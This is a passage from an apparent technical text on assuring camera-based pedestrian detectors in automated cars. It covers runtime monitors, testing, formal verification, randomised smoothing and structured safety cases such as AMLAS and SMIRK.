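| Medium | 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Low | 99% | 1 in 50,000 | 200 |

Published camera-based monitors are far from these figures. When the anomaly detector SAFe is set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, it could raise roughly 22 false alarms per kilometre by the earlier estimate. That is about 2,000 times as many as the medium threshold allows.

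Even the medium threshold is too sensitive if every alarm triggers hard braking. Over 10 million km, the detector alone would fail in 20 encounters, and the monitor would catch 19 of them. It would also raise 100,000 false alarms. If the car behind hit the braking car in one of every 1,000 false alarms, the monitor would cause 100 rear-end collisions.

Braking gently at first reduces the number of rear-end collisions caused by false alarms. The car brakes fully only if it still detects the object when the remaining distance equals the stopping distance. If the car starts to slow at 2 m/s² when the object is 40 m away, the time before it has to brake fully rises from 1.5 s to almost 3 s. If nine in ten false alarms clear up in that time, the number of rear-end collisions falls to about 10.

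Other signals call for other reactions:

| Signal | Reaction |
|---|---|
| A tracked pedestrian's box disappears | Keep the person at the predicted position and slow down |
| Inner features stay unfamiliar for several seconds | Drive more slowly |
| Dirt covers the lens, or visibility falls below 150 m | Hand over to a driver who is ready, or otherwise pull over and stop |

Handing control to the driver is useless when a pedestrian is 40 m away, because the car would cover that distance in under three seconds. It suits conditions that develop slowly, and it works only in cars with an attentive driver. Stopping is also risky, particularly in a tunnel or just beyond a bend, so the car should look for a safe place first.

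### When detector and monitor share a blind spot

The most dangerous failure occurs when the detector is wrong with high confidence and the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose the detector treats a wheelchair user as part of a parked bicycle in an otherwise ordinary image. Its confidence in "background" is high, its internal features resemble those from training, and all five members of an ensemble agree because each was trained on too few examples of wheelchair users.

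Monitors that use the detector's internal values are especially vulnerable to what the detector misses. Mohseni and colleagues trained a second network to predict a steering network's errors from maps of the pixels that influenced its output. Such a monitor has little useful information if the steering network ignored the pixels that mattered. Feature density has a similar limitation because it can assess only the detections that the detector proposes.

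A monitor's average catch rate can hide poor performance on high-confidence errors. Suppose a monitor based on the detector's confidence catches 99% of failures in which that confidence is low and 10% of those in which it is high. If 30% of all failures are high-confidence, the monitor catches only 72% overall, and the car still fails in about 1 of 1,800 encounters. The lidar check should do better on the wheelchair user, because lidar can detect a solid object regardless of the camera network's output. But heavy rain can degrade both sensors at once, so the car also needs a rainfall limit in its ODD and a way to measure rainfall.

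Developers have to test a runtime monitor on the detector's actual failures, because images the detector handles correctly show only how often the monitor raises false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of failures, it must catch 59 out of 59 independent failures. If the detector fails once per 500,000 km, collecting that many would take almost 30 million km of driving. Staged scenes and recorded misses can shorten the test, but they have to include different kinds of failure.

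## Testing and formal verification

A runtime monitor can only limit the harm from errors that remain in the detector, so the team has to find as many as possible before release. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* distinguishes verification, which gathers objective evidence that a product meets its stated requirements, from validation, which gathers evidence that it suits its intended use. Validation can therefore fail because the requirements were wrong.

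The example detector must report pedestrians before they are within 19 m. It could meet that requirement in every test and still be unsafe, because on a wet road with weaker braking the car needs 26 m to stop. More verification would not reveal the problem, because the requirement itself is wrong. Uber's designers made this kind of mistake when they did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

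Engineers test a network by running it on chosen inputs, which can reveal failures but cannot rule out failures on other inputs. Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a defined set.

### Tests that need no labels

A test needs a correct answer to compare with the network's output, and labels are expensive. A metamorphic test instead states how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. For the example detector, such relations might be:

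| Change to the image | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Mirror the image | Every box moves to its mirrored position |
| Add light artificial rain | The same pedestrians, with boxes in nearly the same places |
| Paste a parked car onto an empty stretch of kerb | One new box for the car, with all others unchanged |

DeepTest (Tian et al., 2018) applied this idea to networks that turn camera images into steering angles. It changed the images' brightness and contrast, blurred and rotated them, and added fog and rain. The steering angle should hardly change, because the road is the same. The researchers set the tolerance in proportion to the network's ordinary error, since a stricter limit would flag harmless variation. They found thousands of violations in three of the best networks from a public self-driving competition.

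Suppose the example detector finds 8,000 pedestrians in unlabelled recordings and loses 400 of them when software adds light rain. People then need to check only those 400 cases. A streak of rain may really hide a distant person in some of them, and the team should discard those cases. The test cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the detector misses both with and without rain.

### Differential tests and neuron coverage

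A differential test runs several networks on the same image. If one reports a pedestrian and another does not, at least one is wrong, and a person can decide which. DeepXplore, published by Pei and colleagues in 2017, searches for such disagreements. It starts with an image x that all networks assign to class c, picks one network j, and changes the image to increase

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x) − λ₁ · F_j(x) + λ₂ · f_n(x),

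where F_k(x) is network k's confidence in class c. The first two terms keep the other networks confident while lowering the confidence of network j. The last term raises the output f_n of a neuron that no earlier test has activated. DeepXplore follows the gradient of this sum, as an adversarial attack does, but restricts the changes to ones such as different lighting or small dark patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

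The last term is meant to increase neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. The idea comes from code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run. Code coverage is of little use for a network because a single image runs nearly every line of its code. If a test set activates 7,000 of 10,000 neurons, its neuron coverage is 70%, and the other 3,000 neurons might affect the network's behaviour in ways the tests haven't checked.

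### Fuzzing and concolic testing

Fuzzing changes inputs at random and keeps the changes that lead to new behaviour. TensorFuzz, which Odena and Goodfellow introduced in 2018, stores the activations that each test image produces in the network. If a changed image produces activations far from all the stored ones, the program adds the image to its collection and changes it further. Odena and Goodfellow used this method to find images on which a network and its quantised version disagree. A team could use it to compare the example detector before and after compression, looking for differences that its test images do not show.

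Random changes to an image rarely activate a particular neuron. Concolic testing (the name blends "concrete" and "symbolic") computes a suitable change instead. It runs the network on one image and records which neurons are active. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function, so a solver can look for the smallest change that switches one chosen neuron.

For example, a neuron that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) is active at x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5. If the solver may change both inputs, it can switch the neuron off by setting both to 0.75. Sun and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers in 2018. Solving a new problem for every neuron is slow in a network with millions of neurons, and the resulting image may not look like anything a camera would record.

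### The dispute over neuron coverage

In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage makes a test set better. They added a term to standard attack algorithms that rewards activating more neurons. Higher coverage led to images that exposed fewer errors, looked less natural and spread the network's answers less evenly across the classes. Raising neuron coverage could therefore make a test set less useful.

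Shenao Yan and colleagues also found in 2020 that coverage-driven methods exposed fewer defects than methods that follow the gradient of the loss. Zhou Yang and colleagues confirmed this in 2022 with a larger network and higher-resolution images. But their work also provides the best argument for coverage-driven methods, because training on images from gradient attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had found. The two approaches therefore seem to expose different weaknesses.

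Others replied that the basic idea was sound but that neuron coverage was too crude a measure, because it treats each neuron separately and records only whether it crossed a threshold. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed NLC, a measure that describes how the outputs of a whole layer vary and which neurons vary together. They report that NLC correlates significantly with the diversity of a test set, and that using it to guide changes to images exposes more varied errors.

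Aghababaeyan and colleagues measured the diversity of the test images instead of the activity of the tested network's neurons. They used a separate pretrained network to turn each image into a vector, then calculated the vectors' geometric diversity. For two vectors of length 1, this is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between them. Two nearly identical street scenes with a cosine of 0.99 score 0.02, and two different ones with a cosine of 0.2 score 0.96. They grouped misclassified images that probably shared a cause and counted each group as one fault. Geometric diversity was a far better indicator of how many faults a test set would reveal than existing coverage criteria were, and it took less time to compute.

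Measures such as neuron coverage can help a team choose which recordings to label or spot a repetitive test set. They do not estimate how often the detector fails on the road, so "95% neuron coverage" in a safety argument is not evidence that the detector fails in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters.

### Searching for failures in simulation

The tests above mostly judge single outputs, while simulation can test whether the car stops. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Chen and Yang, 2023) lists what a driving simulator has to model, including the sensors, the vehicle's motion, pedestrians' shapes and movements, the streets, and how other people drive.

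There are too many combinations of settings, such as the pedestrian's speed, starting point and coat brightness, to simulate them all. Search-based testing therefore uses the result of each simulation to choose the next:

1. Software simulates 20 random scenes.
2. It scores each one, for instance by the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian.
3. It keeps the scenes with the smallest gaps, combines their settings and changes some of them slightly.
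4. It simulates the new scenes and repeats the process, perhaps 50 times.

The search takes 1,000 simulations, or about 17 hours at one minute each. The score must exclude crashes that no detector could prevent, or the search will soon return only scenarios in which a child steps out 5 m ahead of the car.

In 2018, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used search to test an emergency braking system with pedestrian detection. After several rounds, their software fitted a decision tree that separated dangerous scenes from harmless ones, then concentrated the search on the dangerous regions. This produced 78% more distinct critical scenes than the same kind of search without the tree. The tree also describes the conditions under which the system fails, which is more useful to an engineer than a list of crashes.

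Because the search was designed to find crashes, 200 crashes in 1,000 simulated scenes do not mean that the car fails in 20% of encounters. To estimate the failure rate, the team has to draw scenes at random in proportion to how often they occur in real driving, or correct mathematically for the search's bias toward crashes.

### From the simulator to the test track

Huang and colleagues list the gap between simulation and reality as one of the critical problems of driving simulators. Fremont and colleagues measured it in 2020 with a real automated car on a test track in California. They searched for dangerous pedestrian scenes in simulation, then repeated some of the safe and unsafe scenes on the track. They found that 62.5% of the scenes that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

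Simulation was therefore a good way to choose scenes for the track, but more than a third of the simulated failures did not recur there. Failures that the simulator misses matter more for safety. If about 7% of the scenes that look safe in simulation are unsafe in reality, the simulator cannot support a limit of 1 in 10,000. The percentages probably come from few runs, since they would fit 5 of 8 and 14 of 15, and they apply to one car, one simulator and one type of scene.

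A team should repeat a random sample of simulated scenes on a track with a dummy, including scenes in which the simulated car stopped in time. Repeating only the simulated crashes would show how many were false alarms, but not how many failures the simulator missed.

### Proving a property

A formal proof needs a network with fixed weights, a set of inputs and a property of the output. The following network has two inputs and two neurons:

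h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.3

Suppose a network reports a pedestrian if its output y is positive. The team wants to prove that y is positive for every x₁ from 0.9 to 1.1 and every x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6.

Interval bound propagation computes the range of each value in turn. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so h₁ and h₂ do too. The lower bound on y is then 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1 and the upper bound is 0.7, so the proof fails. But no input produces −0.1, because x₁ has to be 0.9 for h₁ to be 0.3 and 1.1 for h₂ to be 0.7.

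Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping track of how each value depends on the inputs. Both neurons are active for every allowed input, so

y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.3 = 1.3 − 2x₂.

The x₁ terms cancel, and y lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The network classifies every input in the set, including the infinitely many untested ones, as containing a pedestrian.

The proof gets harder if x₁ may range from 0.3 to 1.1. Each neuron can now be active or inactive, so neither is linear over the whole set. The method encloses them between straight lines:

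h₁ ≥ α · (x₁ − x₂), for any α between 0 and 1

h₂ ≤ 0.7 · (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.21.

Software can choose the α that gives the best bound, here α = 0.7. This gives y ≥ 0.79 − 1.4x₂, and this lower bound can fall to −0.05, so the proof narrowly fails even though the true minimum of y is 0.1.

Branch and bound solves this by dividing the problem. For x₁ between 0.7 and 1.1, both neurons are always active again, and y is at least 0.1. For x₁ between 0.3 and 0.7, the straight lines fit more closely and give y ≥ 0.65 − x₂, which is at least 0.05. Since y is positive in both halves, the property holds for the whole set. In large networks, the software usually splits on whether a neuron is active rather than on an input's range.

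Exact solvers use no approximate lines. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) looks for an input that breaks the property and treats each neuron as a choice between two linear cases. If no combination of cases allows such an input, the property is proven. Mixed-integer solvers express the same choice with a variable a that can only be 0 or 1. For h = max(0, z) with z between a negative number l and a positive number u, the conditions are

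h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u · a, h ≤ z − l · (1 − a).

For a ReLU neuron with input z and output h, the constraints force h = z when the binary variable a is 1 and h = 0 when it is 0. Each neuron whose state is undetermined can double the number of cases, so 30 of them may produce more than a billion. Most tools therefore compute fast bounds first and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

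### What the tools can solve in 2026

Each year, developers of verification tools compete on shared problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools. For each property, a tool could prove it, refute it with an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or run out of time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card. In the main part of the competition, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. Its results on seven of the benchmarks show how much depends on the type of problem:

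| Benchmark | Network | What may vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Binarised, 0.9–1.8 million parameters | Every pixel, by up to 1–15 brightness steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| YOLO | Object detector for 52 × 52 pixels | The whole image, within limits | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | About 100,000 parameters | Two input values | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million parameters | From one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
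| MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million parameters | Camera position or angle | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| cGAN | 0.5–68 million parameters | Five inputs to an image generator | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | Five numbers describing two aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 |

The traffic-sign networks recognise 43 kinds of German sign in images of 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels. They are binarised, an extreme form of quantisation that stores most weights as +1 or −1. Two of them classify over 95% of ordinary test images correctly, and the third 82%, but α,β-CROWN proved none of the 45 properties and found counterexamples to 36. It found 34 of these in under six seconds and the other two in about four and five minutes, within a limit of eight minutes. Eight of the nine unsolved properties fall at every fifth place in the list of results, as they would if they tested the smallest of the five perturbations. The networks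 may therefore withstand a change of one brightness step, but nobody has proved this.

The YOLO benchmark is closer to the example detector. It replaces the main part of the object detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller network, trained on attacked images. The network predicts five boxes in each of 169 cells. A property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties, with an average time limit of five minutes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds without branch and bound, proved only eight.

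If the example detector's camera records 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, each of its images has about 770 times as many values as an image in this benchmark. If the team shrank the camera images to 52 pixels wide, a pedestrian 40 m away would be about one pixel high.

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the 138-million-parameter VGGNet16, several in about nine seconds each, so network size alone is no longer the main obstacle to verification. How the network was trained and how large a change is allowed matter a great deal. Another benchmark used networks trained specifically to make proofs possible. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, one of these networks classified 83.5% of the unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% against changes of 2/255. In the test with changes of 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% of the unaltered images correctly, and 35.5%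 were certified. As with adversarial training, greater robustness came with lower accuracy on ordinary images.

### How far to trust a proof

Verification tools can contain errors. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result or invalid counterexample in the main part of the competition. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, returned none, although its developers had written it in two months mostly with an AI coding assistant.

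The scoring detects a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full points because no other tool found a valid counterexample. Its proofs may be correct, but ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so a safety argument should not rely on these proofs unless they are checked. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that other software can verify.

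Rounding can also invalidate a proof. In a benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of 50 properties and Vibecheck refuted 17. These total 51, so at least one property received both verdicts. The rules allow this if a counterexample breaks the property only within a small numerical tolerance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes counterexamples that broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold on the car's chip, especially after quantisation. The team should verify the quantised network and require a margin, for example y > 0.01 instead of y > 0.

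### Proofs about boxes

The braking software also needs to know where the pedestrian is, so a useful property would limit how far the predicted box can move. Suppose a tool proves that each edge of the predicted box stays within 4 pixels of the corresponding edge of a 40 × 100 pixel labelled box. The team wants to know whether the overlap (IoU) between the two boxes always stays above 0.5.

A simple interval calculation divides the smallest possible intersection by the largest possible union:

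2,944 / 6,240 = 0.47.

This fails for the same reason as the interval bounds in the small network. No single predicted box can give both the smallest intersection and the largest union, because the first requires a box that is too small and the second requires one that is too big. Checking the extreme positions of the edges together shows that the worst case is a box of 32 × 92 pixels, with an IoU of 2,944 / 4,000 = 0.74.

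Cohen and colleagues developed a method of this kind in 2024 and tested it on detectors for handwritten digits and for runways seen from a landing aircraft. It produced better bounds than plain interval arithmetic. The method starts from proven limits on the box edges, which become loose in large networks. A full proof would also have to cover the software that removes duplicate boxes, because a small change in confidence can change which of two boxes is kept. The YOLO benchmark avoids this step by checking the network's raw output.

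### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large for such proofs, randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and takes the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that, if this answer has a probability of at least p, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

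Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network recognises a pedestrian in all 1,000 noisy copies. With 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 0.993, and R is about 0.62. At 30 ms per copy, the calculation takes 30 seconds, so the method suits testing before release but is too slow for use while driving. With 100,000 copies, R rises only to 0.95, and the calculation takes 50 minutes.

With a radius of 0.62, an attacker cannot flip the answer by changing one pixel value by 0.6, which is more than half the brightness range. But if a change affects every value of a 1,920 × 1,080 image equally, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.06 of one brightness step in each value. Rain and fog change images far more than that. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed network, which has to recognise people in very noisy images and is usually less accurate than the original.

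Chiang and colleagues extended smoothing to object detectors in 2020. They take the median of each box coordinate over the noisy copies, because a few extreme boxes could shift an average by any amount. For a change of size ε, the median stays between two percentiles of the original noisy results, Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ). If ε and σ are both 0.25, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the lower edge of the box is at row 500 at the 16th percentile and row 506 at the 84th, no change of size 0.25 can move the median outside those rows. The method works with any detector and needs no retraining, but the guarantee also depends on correctly matching boxes between the noisy copies.

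### Nobody can write down "pedestrian"

Critics of formal verification object that it proves the wrong property, though they accept the mathematics. Teams want to prove that the detector finds every pedestrian, but nobody can define the set of all images that contain one, so most proofs cover only small changes to chosen images.

These sets are so small that they often exclude even the next camera image, so a proof for one image may not apply to the next. In the 50 ms between images, the example car travels 0.7 m, and a pedestrian 40 m away grows by less than one pixel in the image. Where a dark coat meets a pale wall, that growth can change a pixel's brightness by dozens of steps, while a typical proof covers changes of only two or three.

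The choice of images causes a second problem. A team can prove that the detector keeps finding a pedestrian only if it finds that pedestrian in the original image. If the detector misses a wheelchair user, a tool could prove at most that the detector also misses them in all similar images. The share of test images with a proof is an estimate from a sample. If tools prove the property for 92% of the sampled images, the result indicates how well the detector resists the stated change, but gives no information about people whom the sample leaves out.

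### Proofs about motion, generated images and braking

One reply is to verify networks against changes that occur in the world instead of changes to separate pixels. The MetaRoom benchmark checks whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves or turns. Software computes the range of values each pixel can take during the movement from a dense three-dimensional scan of the room. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are around 0.01 mm or 0.00025°. If each proof covered 0.01 mm in either direction, the example car would need about a million proofs for the 21 m between 40 m and 19 m, for one pedestrian in one pose. The pixel ranges also allow combinations that no camera movement produces, so some of the six counterexamples may be impossible in reality.

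Generative models can represent larger changes with a few numbers. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a given distance, and four other numbers vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and α,β-CROWN checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. It proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted 12. A refutation may mean that the second network misjudged the distance, or that the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place.

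A similar benchmark joins a generator of runway images to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. Such proofs cover every image that the generator can produce within the stated input ranges, so they would not cover images of wheelchair users if the generator had never learned to draw them.

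The remaining option is to verify the parts of the car whose inputs people can define. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five numbers such as distance and speed. When researchers first checked its properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Another benchmark, cersyve, covers control systems over their whole range of states instead of around single examples. α,β-CROWN proved six of its 12 problems and refuted the other six.

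For the example car, a team could prove that the braking software requests full braking at every speed up to 50 km/h whenever a confirmed box in the car's path is within the stopping distance. The team could also prove that the monitor raises an alarm whenever the lidar measures enough points in the path over three scans and the detector outputs no box there. Both proofs would cover every case that meets their conditions, which no road test can do. But the first proof assumes a confirmed box and the second assumes enough lidar points, so neither applies to a pedestrian whom both sensors miss in heavy rain.

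## Assembling the safety argument

By this stage, the team has requirements, checked data, test results, a few proofs and a tested runtime monitor. Each covers part of the risk. A safety argument, also called an assurance case or safety case, uses them to support the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. An assessor who did not build the detector should be able to check every step of the argument.

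### Claims and evidence as a diagram

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts people can trust. Goal structuring notation (GSN) arranges claims and evidence in a tree, with the main claim at the top.

| Part | Name and symbol in GSN | Entry for the example detector |
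|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal, a rectangle | Misses of pedestrians within 40 m are rare enough |
| Strategy | Strategy, a parallelogram | Consider the detector's failures first, then the share that the monitor catches |
| Context | Context, a rounded rectangle | Dry, lit city streets, up to 50 km/h |
| Assumption | Assumption, an oval marked "A" | The brakes slow the car at 8 m/s² |
| Evidence | Solution, a circle | The report on 10,000 test encounters |

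Solid arrows lead from each claim to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows lead to its context and assumptions. A small diamond under a claim marks it as still unsupported.

A safety argument can be weak even when its diagram is tidy. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that GSN gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Some teams also draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

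### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to cover AI in road vehicles. It works alongside two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 applies if a faulty memory chip corrupts the example detector's output, while ISO 21448 applies if the detector runs as built but overlooks a man in a dark coat. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the reasons a learned component overlooks him, such as training data with too few dark coats.

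According to Chen and colleagues, the specification extends the safety lifecycle in ISO 26262 to AI. The manufacturer has to identify hazards specific to AI, define the boundaries and interfaces of the AI component, validate the quality and coverage of the data, and monitor the component in operation. Another document, ISO/TS 5083, covers the automated driving system as a whole. The team still has to choose its own thresholds, as the BSI use case for stop signs illustrates.

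ISO/PAS 8800 is not yet a full standard. ISO has been revising it since February 2026 and began a separate report on use cases in June 2026. A team using the 2024 edition should record which steps of its safety argument depend on that edition, so that the team can check those steps against the revision.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, specifies what to produce at each stage of development. For the example detector, the stages would be:

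1. Scoping: decide which of the car's safety requirements the detector has to meet.
2. Safety requirements: turn these into limits such as a maximum failure rate per encounter.
3. Data: specify, collect and check separate data for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Learning: train the network and check it on the internal test data.
5. Verification: test it on data that had no influence on training.
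6. Deployment: integrate it into the car and test the whole system in its ODD.

Stages two to six of AMLAS each end with an argument built from a GSN template, and the process yields 34 documents, datasets and other items. Teams repeat a stage when a later one reveals a problem. Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for relying on manual work and focusing more on development than on changes after release.

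### One branch for the example detector

"Rare enough" needs a number before anyone can check it. The limit from the requirements is one failure in 10,000 encounters, where a failure means that nothing warns the braking software about a pedestrian in the car's path before the distance falls to 19 m. The team splits this limit between the detector and the lidar monitor:

P(no warning) = P(detector fails) × P(monitor stays silent, given that the detector fails)

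1/10,000 = 1/500 × 1/20.

This calculation does not require the two to fail independently, because the team measures the monitor on the detector's own failures.

To be 95% confident that both limits hold, the team needs 97.5% confidence in each, because 95% confidence in each would give only 90% for both. The detector would meet its limit with ten failures in 10,000 test encounters, which bound its failure rate at about 1 in 540. The monitor would have to be tested on 72 detector failures and catch them all. Only ten of these would come from the test encounters, so the other 62 have to come from staged scenes and earlier recordings.

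| Evidence | What it supports | What it assumes | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: an audit finds no overlap with training drives, and people relabel a random sample | The test encounters represent the ODD, and their labels are correct | The recorded streets and people resemble those the car will meet | A reviewer finds no wheelchair users in the data |
| Training: robust training lowers the miss rate on altered images | The detector copes with changes of light and with sensor noise | Altered images affect the network as real conditions do | New recordings at night show no improvement |
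| Testing: 10 failures in 10,000 encounters | The detector fails in at most 1 of 500 encounters | The encounters are independent and occur in the same mix as on the road | The same 300 people account for most encounters, or the team has since changed the compiler |
| Monitoring: an alarm in 72 of 72 detector failures | The monitor catches at least 95% of failures in time | Staged failures resemble real ones | Some black clothing reflects too little laser light for the lidar |

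The numbers in the safety argument come only from the tests of the detector and the monitor. The data and training evidence support the assumption that these numbers also apply on the road. If the audit fails, "10 in 10,000" still correctly describes the test result, but it is no longer a valid upper bound on the failure rate in traffic. Engineers can later check the same assumption against reports from cars in service. Heatmaps can reveal that the network relies on a shortcut, which would be a defeater (a reason to doubt the argument), but they are weak evidence that no shortcut exists.

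The branch covers dry streets only. Wet roads, with their longer stopping distance, need a separate branch with its own tests.

### How KI Absicherung linked evidence to claims

The KI Absicherung project started from a contract that lists the detector's guarantees, such as finding pedestrians up to a certain distance and degree of occlusion, and its assumptions, such as a known image quality. The project then traced how the detector could fail to meet these guarantees. For example, a gap in the training data might make the network brittle, causing it to miss a pedestrian in glare.

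The project distinguished four kinds of evidence that can address different points in this chain: direct measurements of failure rates, tests for particular weaknesses, evidence that steps taken during development worked, and evidence that monitors limit harm on the road. It considered direct measurement alone unlikely to give a statistically meaningful failure rate, because a network can behave differently on inputs that differ only slightly from the tested ones.

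To produce the evidence, specialists worked together in "evidence workstreams":

1. A method developer and a safety engineer choose a measure against a known weakness from a catalogue.
2. A test engineer designs a test of whether it works.
3. A data engineer checks that there are enough data for a statistically significant result.
4. The method developer implements the measure and runs the test.
5. The safety engineer decides whether the result can go into the argument.

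If the measure fails, the team combines it with others or picks a new one. Designing the test first makes it harder to choose a metric afterwards that makes the measure look better than it is. If the team tries many measures, some useless ones will still pass by chance, so any that pass need a second test on new data.

One analysis plotted each pedestrian's height in the image against how well a network had outlined them. Taller pedestrians generally scored better, but some scored badly, and several of these were riding bicycles. This gave the engineers a specific hypothesis to test, which is more useful in a safety argument than a slightly better average score.

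The project concluded that a safety argument can be convincing only if the system's design explicitly accounts for the network's weaknesses and the team can determine the remaining failure rate with enough confidence. How much remaining risk society should accept was still an open question.

### SMIRK's published safety case

SMIRK is a driver-assistance system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents its complete safety case, with all 34 AMLAS items, and the team also published the code and data. The ODD is deliberately simple, covering only rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

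When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a small detector, YOLOv5s, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the contents of the bounding box around the pedestrian resemble the training images. The car brakes only if the contents do resemble them and the detection also satisfies simple rules, such as that a pedestrian cannot be in midair.

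SMIRK's monitor therefore prevents braking, whereas the example car's monitor triggers it. The team judged that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but cannot counteract unnecessary emergency braking. This reasoning would not apply to a car without an attentive driver.

The training, internal test and verification data each contained different simulated people. A separate company tested the finished network on 208,884 verification images:

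| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

SMIRK needed the monitor to meet the limit on false detections, but the monitor also rejected real people. Misses within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involved one figure, a male construction worker. With the monitor, the system missed him in 3.8% of images, compared with 0.13% for the only woman in the verification data. His clothing is the likely cause, since the people in the training data wore casual or business clothes. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK keeps ignoring it, so one wrong rejection can last for the whole encounter.

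The published results still pass because the 7% limit applies to the average over everyone. A limit for each group would have drawn attention to the construction worker. The safety case identifies children as the most difficult group, mainly because the detector misses them at long range.

The team also ran 25 complete braking scenarios with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them, including four with the construction worker, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which barely slowed before the impact. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with cubes, cones and other shapes. It also behaved as required when the team repeated the scenarios with small random changes. Even if all 50 pedestrian runs had been random, independent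 encounters, they would only show that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 6% of such encounters.

All this evidence comes from a simulator. Every simulated person had the same radar signature, and the team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. Its industrial partners were also highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the team removed most records of who had contributed what. For a car on public roads, an assessor would need to know who is responsible for each part of the argument.

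### From concerns to yes-or-no requirements

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* organises a safety argument around possible weaknesses instead of stages of development. The team selects the safety concerns that apply to its system and splits each into goals. It then turns every goal into a requirement that is either met or not met, and measures and improves the system until it meets them all. A table records the development stage at which each requirement applies.

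The method's worked example is a network that finds the track in camera images for a driverless regional train. To address wrong labels, annotators have to pass a test on the labelling guidelines and people have to review a fixed share of the labels. The team also trains one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on deliberately damaged ones. The difference between their scores must stay below a limit ε:

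|score(accurate labels) − score(damaged labels)| ≤ ε.

This indicates how much harm undetected label errors of the same kind could do. The paper leaves it to a team of safety, AI and railway experts to choose the value of ε.

One requirement for synthetic data limits the difference between the network's average scores on real and synthetic images. This could miss a serious mismatch, because the averages can be similar even if the network fails on different images in each set. Another requirement compares the network's internal activity on real and synthetic images and might reveal the mismatch.

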